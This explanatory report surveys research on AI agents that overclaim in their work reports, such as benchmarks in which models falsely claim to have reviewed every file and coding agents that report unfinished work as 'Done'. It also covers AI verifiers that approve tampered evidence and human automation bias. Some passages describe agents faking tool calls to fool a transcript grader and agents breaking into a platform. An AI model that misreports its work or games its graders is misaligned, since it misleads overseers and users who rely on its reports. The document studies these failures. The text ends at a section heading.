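Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use almost the same definition. An agent overclaims when its final response contradicts evidence in its own context (the text the model can draw on as it writes). A checker can apply this test without guessing the agent's intentions. The test also separates overclaims from ordinary hallucinations, which a checker has to compare with a source document or the outside world.

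### What formal verification covers

"Verified" has a much stricter meaning when it refers to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. For the billing service, the specification might be:

For every customer c and invoice number n, if the service returns invoice n to c, then c owns n.

Suppose the code looks up the owner of invoice n, returns the invoice if the owner is c, and refuses otherwise. The proof has two cases. If c is the owner, the service returns the invoice, as the specification allows. If c is not the owner, the service returns nothing, so it can't break the rule. These two cases cover every possible customer and invoice number, whereas 40 test requests cover only 40 combinations. A program called a proof checker can check each step, so readers don't have to trust the author.

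Suppose the invoice page also creates a download link that never expires and works for anyone who has it. A customer forwards the link, and a stranger opens the invoice without logging in. The proof is still valid despite this leak, because the specification covers only what the service returns to customers. The proof also assumes that the login system identifies customers correctly and that the list of owners is right.

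An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a specification that is easy to prove. For example, it could prove that a service answers every request with either an invoice or a refusal, which would be true even if the service showed every invoice to everybody. Readers who are told that software is "formally verified" therefore need to see the specification, just as readers of an audit opinion need to see the criteria. Tausch and colleagues have tested how the phrase affects trust.

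### Twelve models on five reviews

Most machine-generated reports contain no proof that the agent did the work it describes. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often an agent's claims about its work match the transcript. The agent receives a set of files and must write a short brief, including an account of how it scoped the review. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team.

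The tasks contain between 100 and 519 files. Smyth and colleagues checked that each task's files fit in the context window of every proprietary model they tested. The billing service takes up only 3.5% of the smallest of these windows, so lack of room can't explain why those models left files unread.

They tested eight proprietary models and four that anyone can download, with 20 runs per model on each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if the agent, or a subagent to which it had delegated part of the work, saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is generous enough that in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

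Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports from those runs:

| What the agent wrote about its coverage | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Of these reports, 80.4% were misleading (the first two rows combined). The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one audit of the billing service, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read the full source code after opening 41 of the 100 files, and it missed all four defects the researchers had planted. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read 240 proofs in full after opening one.

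Omissions can be harder to spot because every statement in a report may be true. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it hadn't read 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Claude Opus 5 did much better in one proof review, where it listed how many proofs it had read line by line in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

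Agents claimed a complete review 775 times but touched every file in only 366 runs, so at most 47% of those claims could be true.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half of 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, agents touched an average of 97% of the files instead of 87%, and reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. A user may care more about the total number of misleading reports, which fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

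### What a clean report is worth

The planted defects make it possible to calculate how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose a service has an even chance of containing one defect, and the agent never raises a false alarm. If the agent misses a share m of defects, it will issue a clean report whenever the defect is absent and in a share m of the cases where it is present. The chance that a defect remains is then

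P(defect | clean report) = 0.5m ÷ (0.5m + 0.5) = m ÷ (1 + m)

| Type of run | Planted defects missed | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) | 24% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) | 37% |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) | 30% |
| Disclosed the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) | 43% |

A reader who sees only the word "complete" can't tell whether the 24% or the 37% applies. If agents claimed completeness in every run that touched all the files, the first two groups together missed 46% of the defects, and a report of "complete" lowers the chance that a defect remains from 50% to about 32%. The report is still evidence, but few customers would call such a service secure.

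Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the review was better. Readers can still learn from it that someone has to check what the agent did not.

Most of the harm comes from unread text, and the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Some of the difference between 32% and 58% may also come from the mix of tasks, because harder tasks could produce both more false claims and more missed defects.

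Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by trying drafts on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaims, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews and probably overstate the problem for short ones. The model that judged the reports seems to have been consistent. When it judged all 774 reports eight times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, but this doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

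As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published OverclaimBench results for newer models, and the developers' own tests measure other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert falsehoods that seem to do little harm.

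A developer's general description of a model is also a weak guide to whether the model did the checking it claims. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as better at checking its own work and advises developers to drop the verification instructions they wrote for older models. Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate in OverclaimBench, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs.

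### Reports from real coding sessions

A test designed to be demanding enough to produce overclaims can't measure how common they are in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the records that came before it, and a second verified the result. The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

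An unfaithful claim is a statement about the agent's work or results that is false or goes beyond its records. The term covers overclaims as well as other errors, such as a wrong explanation of why a program failed. To find out what such claims look like, the researchers separately collected 339 from cases where a user objected and the agent then conceded. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

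The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. A third filtered a code checker's output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then wrote "All clean". The line meant only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

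A "passed" label can also be out of date. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *AgentSWE* identifies nine reports that the agents' own records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they fit Spence's theory of signals. An agent has little to gain from falsely admitting failure, so an admission is more credible than a claim of success.

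Anthropic has found similar behaviour. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the company's account of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, in which the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

The 37% figure comes from sessions that developers chose to record and publish with their code, and agents may behave differently on private company projects. The figure could also be too low for the sample itself, because the researchers left some claims unresolved but still counted those reports in the total.

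Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims and compare each with the session's records. The types of error they found in the 339 claims guide its checks. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
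|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |

These rates imply that about 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones. A reader who believed every claim would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 97% for a reader who believed only the claims that FaithDetector left unflagged. The true benefit may be smaller, because the detector was scored against the researchers' own judgements, which could share some of its mistakes.

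*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) has a sound principle as its title but offers very little evidence for it. Lei and Lei rechecked ten announcements of code fixes on a platform where AI agents work together. In four cases, they couldn't confirm that the promised code was in the file the announcement named. With only ten announcements, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

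By the study's own breakdown, the code turned up somewhere in all four cases. It was in a different file twice and in a different directory once, and the study describes the remaining failure as "not reproducible". The study also failed three claims because the file had not changed after the announcement, but a programmer who fixes a fault before announcing it would fail that test too. One author operated the account that made the announcements, so the study can't show how often AI agents misreport their fixes.

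### Whether a second machine helps

A company might ask a second AI agent to check the first one's report. FaithDetector suggests that this can work when the checker has the full transcript and knows which errors to look for.

The same idea failed completely in an experiment reported in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026). The paper studies agents that change the settings of computer networks. After each change, a system collects output from the routers, which direct traffic, and decides whether the change worked. The researchers made four altered copies of each of six sound evidence files. Each copy had one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from a command that wasn't part of the check, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw router output.

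Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. By Edelman's test, their approval provided no evidence, because they approved sound and defective files equally often. Each verifier also judged every file three times and never changed its verdict, so a company that took repeated agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

A simple rule-based program accepted the six sound files and rejected all 24 altered ones. The researchers had written it specifically to catch those four defects, so the comparison is unfair to the verifiers. The system's ordinary rules did not cover the defects and accepted all 24 altered files, much as the proof about the billing service missed the download link. Both verifiers were small models, and a stronger one might do better.

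Another of their tests used 27 files with evidence that came from the wrong router, replaced the genuine record or was out of date. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while rules about the source and age of the evidence rejected them all. Software can enforce these rules on reports about any subject.

A verifier can also fail because it never receives the facts it needs. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool fetched at most 20 documents. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. An agent that saw only this output could not learn the true number, and neither could a verifier that compared the agent's answer with the output.

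Jeffries tested agents on four kinds of missing information. In each case the search result stayed the same, but one version of the output left the information out and the other included it:

| Information left out | False or unsupported answers without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| Whether the tool cut the list short | 62% | 0% |
| Whether a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
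| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries then wrote a false answer for each case and showed it to three AI verifiers. For the first three kinds of missing information, the verifiers accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the incomplete output and 0 times out of 90 with the complete output. Clearer wording hardly helped with identifiers. For those, he recommends that software reject the wrong type of number.

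Jeffries calls all these false answers overclaims. Under Smyth and colleagues' definition, many of them would be factual errors instead, because nothing in the agent's records contradicted them. The distinction matters because a detector that compares a report with its transcript can't catch an error that also appears in the transcript.

Jeffries also tested what would have helped the verifiers. He had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers written by agents, which gave 92 verdicts per condition. They accepted the answer 88 times when asked whether it was supported and 90 times when asked whether it was correct. When they also received the missing facts, they still called the answer supported 56 times but never called it correct. To reject every false answer, they needed both the missing facts and a question that made those facts relevant.

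The experiment used one archive system and cases Jeffries chose because he knew their faults. Some of the complete outputs also included instructions on how the agent should treat the new information, so the disclosure alone may have had a smaller effect. Still, the same failure could easily happen in security work. If a scanner stops after 140 files and prints "scan finished, no issues found", the auditing agent may repeat this, a second agent may approve it, and the customer will see two machines in agreement.

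### Training that rewards apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to overclaim. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If the grader has only the final report, it can't distinguish work the agent did from work the agent only described.

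Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a convincing report of a complete review and 0.6 points for an honest report of a partial one. The grader opens the transcript in a share q of cases and gives no points if it finds a false claim. A model that has read only some of the files can expect 1 − q points for overclaiming and 0.6 for honesty, so overclaiming scores better unless the grader opens at least 40% of the transcripts. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so the model can learn to overclaim without intending to deceive.

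The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, as Smyth and colleagues recount. They also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that simulates tool output learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from AI judges rose, but its accuracy did not. These findings fit the explanation, but Smyth and colleagues did not test whether such rewards caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench.

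They also offer an explanation that doesn't require the graders to have made mistakes. The training tasks may have been short enough that whenever a model wrote "I read every file", it had. Training would then never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false claims would appear only on longer tasks. In that case the fix would be longer and more tedious training tasks, whereas the first explanation suggests using graders that inspect the work more closely.

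Some false claims of verification may have a simpler cause, which is that the model misread what it was checking. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also stated in the same reports that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected, which would be a failure of reading as much as of honesty.

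OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have helped, since nobody has published the rate without it. A model could also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports changing both the early training data and the grading, so the fall in flags for serious misbehaviour can't be credited to the grading alone.

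Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. A developer could write three reports on the same finished task, one accurate, one exaggerated and one overly cautious. All three should receive the same score for the work, but only the accurate report should receive full marks for reporting. The cautious version matters because an agent that loses points only for false claims can protect its score by claiming very little.

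A detector could supply such scores for thousands of reports, but training on those scores would favour the false claims that the detector misses. FaithDetector misses 13% of false claims. Grading agents on their transcripts also gives them an incentive to fake the transcripts. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A grader therefore needs a log that the agent cannot edit.

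## Automation bias and why readers check less

A log that the agent can't edit is useful only if somebody opens it. Experiments with pilots, doctors and members of the public suggest that people check less once a machine has given them an answer, even when they know the machine makes mistakes. This tendency is called automation bias, and it is easy to confuse with other reasons for not opening a log.

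Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine. An engineer who ignores a billing agent's logs for a month is complacent even if every report that month is correct. Automation bias affects the engineer's decisions, such as when they accept a false finding that the logs would have exposed.

People who defer to an expert usually can't do the check themselves. A bank that relies on an auditor's opinion can't see the company's invoices, so it depends on the auditor's training, licence and liability. The customer who reads "otherwise secure" in a questionnaire can't see the log either, and may over-trust the report, but diligence alone wouldn't prevent this.

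Skipping a check can also be the right decision. Let p be the share of a tool's findings that are wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that always exposes the error. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

If a check takes $50 of an engineer's time and a false finding wastes $1,000, the engineer should check any tool that is wrong more than 5% of the time. Some tools are wrong less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI model helped pathologists read lung tissue. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those, and its help improved more diagnoses than it worsened.

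Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that behaviour that looks like complacency may often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty. To demonstrate bias, researchers therefore have to give people a source that is more reliable than the machine and see whether they follow the machine anyway.

### Errors of commission and omission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated cockpits with NASA in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies these ideas to language models that audit code with a scanner, since they too can rely too much on a tool.

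A false "confirmed" finding can lead to an error of commission. An engineer may rewrite sound code, or the company may warn its customers about a breach that never happened. When the report is clean, the risk is an error of omission, because nobody looks in the 260 files the agent didn't open.

Engineers often discover that a reported fault is false when they open the code to fix it. A fault the tool misses can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. Readers can therefore come to trust a tool based on the faults it reports and wrongly extend that trust to the code it doesn't flag.

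A review without comments can be weak evidence that a code change has no defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI tools that review code changes, Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third. If a change has a 50% chance of containing one defect, then by the earlier formula for clean reports, a review without comments from a tool that finds 8.1% of defects lowers that chance to about 48%.

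### A classic cockpit experiment

In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed marked points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Over eight flights, 100 events required a response.

Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a student who compared the aid with the gauges and the map had no good reason to follow it when they disagreed.

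| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid caught 59% of the unannounced events, compared with 97% for students without it. General inattention can't explain this difference, because both groups faced the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

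The aid still helped overall, since students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. But on average, each failure did about four times as much harm as each success did good. If students had kept relying on the aid to the same extent, they would have done worse with it than without it once it failed on more than about a fifth of the events.

The students with the aid were not significantly better at following the target. This counts against the defence, based on Alberdi's argument, that they may have sensibly ignored the gauges to concentrate on the joystick. They also underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

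Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes such results to how people direct their attention. People doing several tasks at once shift their attention away from the one a machine handles. Because the machine is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, so they have little reason to start checking again. They can also look at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in the reading. If this account is correct, readers who know that an AI agent makes mistakes may still miss them.

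### Workload, track record and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when several tasks competed for attention, as they do for an engineer who reviews an audit between other jobs. A deadline on a single task may have a different effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then could revise their estimates after seeing an AI model's. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. Time pressure left this rate about the same but made the errors larger.

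The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so when the advice was wrong, the experts must have followed it more than 7% of the time. They had also committed to an estimate before seeing the model's, whereas someone who opens a finished security audit usually has not formed a view of the code.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Readers could therefore rely most on a claim such as "otherwise secure", which has the least evidence behind it.

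A tool's track record also affects how much people rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
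|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that order contributed to their errors.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less after seeing more errors. Failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce their use significantly more than failures on hard ones, although failing at an easy task might seem a worse sign. Readers of a safety report can correct their reliance in this way only for errors they notice, and they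 can't see a missed vulnerability by reading the report.

The audit regulators' guidance on AI depends on accountability as a remedy. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights in 1998, making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Similarly, Skitka's students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

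These results are a reason to doubt that putting an engineer's name on a report will make the engineer read the log. A real signer can lose a licence, though, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in a simulator. The pilots also sometimes remembered seeing indications that had never appeared, so a record of the check is better evidence than even an honest signer's memory of it.

Adding a second person may not help much either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone.

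### Experiments with language models

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied how people check answers that an AI system extracted from a document. Each of 162 members of the public judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, for example by placing a Scottish study in Canada.

One group could open the full article. Another had the three most relevant paragraphs, chosen by a search program. The last had an explanation from a language model and no access to the article. Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted answers (A) and how often its judgements were accurate (C). With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

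w = 0.5 + (A − C) ÷ 0.6

| Material for checking | Average time for a correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | about 26% | about 91% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | about 19% | about 84% | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | about 60% | about 98% | 80.8% |

People with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article, yet were just as confident in their judgements. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly, because the group with explanations also accepted nearly every correct answer. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, that group would have had the highest accuracy, about 95%, while still accepting 60% of the errors. A company that measures only overall accuracy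 could easily miss the problem.

The researchers told this group that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The explanation was therefore much like a "verified" label with no real check behind it. A model told to look for errors might have helped people more.

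This group also had little to compare the explanation with. But people given three paragraphs couldn't open the article either, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers. The difference between the groups was small for single facts and large for lists and summaries, which is worrying for safety reports because "otherwise secure" is a summary.

Training and professional knowledge don't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.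 All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

People may behave differently in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where some doctors received a chatbot's report about a patient before the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without the report, which suggests that the doctors who received it weren't copying it. But doctors can rely on a report without copying it, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when the report was wrong.

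The evidence is thinner for security analysts and financial auditors, because no published experiment seems to have given them a machine-written safety report with planted errors and measured how many they accepted. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 people who monitor networks for attacks named over-reliance on language models as a central concern. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a more reassuring study of 3,090 queries by 45 such analysts, who mainly used language models to interpret data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. It also cites a study of 50 real incidents, which found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details, so an analyst who read only the summary could have made an error of omission.

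AI can also help people find faults. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people who tested AI products for harmful behaviour found significantly more of it with an AI assistant than without one.

Incident records suggest that over-reliance causes harm outside the laboratory. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and all three classified 147 of them (11%) as involving over-reliance. The database covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so the true share could be quite different.

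### Tone, confidence and length

The explanations in the CSIRO experiment gave people arguments as well as extra words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of style. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer by varying a chatbot's tone. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them answers from either a warm, friendly chatbot or a neutral one. Half the answers were wrong. Everyone could look elsewhere for the answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

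People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some people always checked and others never did. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while ordinary web searches didn't predict accuracy. This result is slightly more encouraging about using a second AI system than the tests in which AI verifiers approved every altered file, but people chose where to look, so the second system may not have caused the higher accuracy.

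Length can persuade people too. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This may be because people still take length as a sign of effort.

Confident wording seems to have a similar effect, judging by a 2024 experiment on hedging by Sunnie Kim and others. People answered medical questions with help from an AI system that sometimes expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". Irons and colleagues write that these phrases lowered people's trust and made their answers more accurate. Yazan and colleagues add that people with the AI's help were still less accurate than people without it. A security report that calls every finding "confirmed" gives its readers no such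 expression of doubt.

Explanations have mixed effects on over-reliance. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that an explanation alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong ones. It suggests that a source makes checking easier, whereas an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance if checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. A reproducer meets this condition, but a three-paragraph argument that the code is probably safe does not.

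Most of these experiments used short questions with known answers, whereas safety reports are longer and more technical. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse among clinicians, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Readers who distrust AI text

Much research finds the opposite problem, that people trust AI-generated work too little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted work less once they learned that AI had helped produce it. This happened even among people who already suspected AI use. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-generated.

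Experts may be especially sceptical. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than a person's. It is strongest among highly trained people. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford and colleagues, 2022) reports the same tendency among financial auditors. When evidence contradicted a client's estimate, auditors proposed smaller corrections if the evidence came from their firm's AI system than if it came from a human specialist. An experienced engineer might likewise dismiss a real vulnerability because an AI agent reported it.

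Readers feel this kind of distrust only if they know or suspect that a machine wrote the text. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written self-descriptions and were right only 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. People who write with language models every day do much better. In 4.4% of the 863 critical reviews of bestselling books that Dibia sampled, the reviewer suspected AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI. Some reviewers pointed to signs such as an author who didn't seem to exist. A customer who reads one pasted sentence in a security questionnaire doesn't see any such signs.

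Disclosure experiments mostly measure trust, while experiments on automation bias measure reliance, and people's trust in an aid doesn't always match their reliance on it. Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Readers also differ in how often they check. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that writes literature reviews, and 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. These are only stated intentions, but they fit Yazan and colleagues' finding that some people always check and others never do.

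Over-trust seems most likely when readers need an answer quickly, have not formed a view, would need a long time to check the text, and have seen no recent errors. Distrust is more likely when they know that a machine wrote the text, are judging the quality of the work, or are experts who already have an opinion. Both can occur in the same company. For example, an engineer might ignore a real finding from the agent while a compliance officer passes on an unsupported one.

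General distrust doesn't correct over-trust, because it applies to true and false claims alike. An engineer who distrusts AI and discards half of an agent's "confirmed" findings at random will leave about half of the real faults among them unfixed, and the remaining findings will be no more reliable than before.

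## Whether a label itself raises trust

In the experiments where people followed a faulty cockpit aid or accepted a language model's explanation, they were responding to the machine's whole output, so the results can't show how much the word "verified" adds. To measure that, researchers have to show people the same thing with and without the label.

The claim that labels cause over-trust rests on four premises:

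1. Readers notice the label.
2. They take it to mean more than it does.
3. This raises their trust.
4. Higher trust changes what they do, for example by leading them to skip a check.

Even if each of the four premises is often true, all four may be true of only a few readers. Suppose 70% of readers notice the label, 60% of those overestimate what it means, half of those trust the report more as a result, and half of those then skip a check they would have made. The label then changes the behaviour of about one reader in ten, which could still matter for a report that goes to thousands of customers. A label can also change behaviour without affecting trust, as when a compliance officer forwards a "certified" report only because the customer's form requires a certificate.

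### Noticing and understanding a label

The best evidence on whether people notice labels comes from web browsers, which used a padlock icon to mark an encrypted connection. Schechter and colleagues removed the padlock and the "https" prefix during simulated online banking, and every participant still typed in a password. In Dhamija and colleagues' test with fake websites, 32% of participants referred to the padlock when deciding whether to trust a site. Readers of a security audit will almost certainly see the word "confirmed" in the heading of a finding, but they may well not notice that another finding lacks it.

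People who do notice a label often misread it. In 1999 Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops after checking their business practices and security. As Tausch and colleagues recount, the seal also raised shoppers' expectations of the products, which nobody had checked. Patients made a similar mistake when they took the CE mark on PIP breast implants as proof that someone had tested them.

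The wording of a label can affect what people infer from it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, although neither word refers to ease of use. A label can therefore improve a product's general image without significantly changing how people judge particular cases.

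Readers judge a certificate better when they are told what it covers. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that for high-risk uses, people considered a certificate for the AI application itself more trustworthy than one for the development process or the management system. For low-risk uses, management system certificates seemed most effective. Readers can't make this distinction when a vendor advertises only "certified AI".

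### Certified and verified investment advisers

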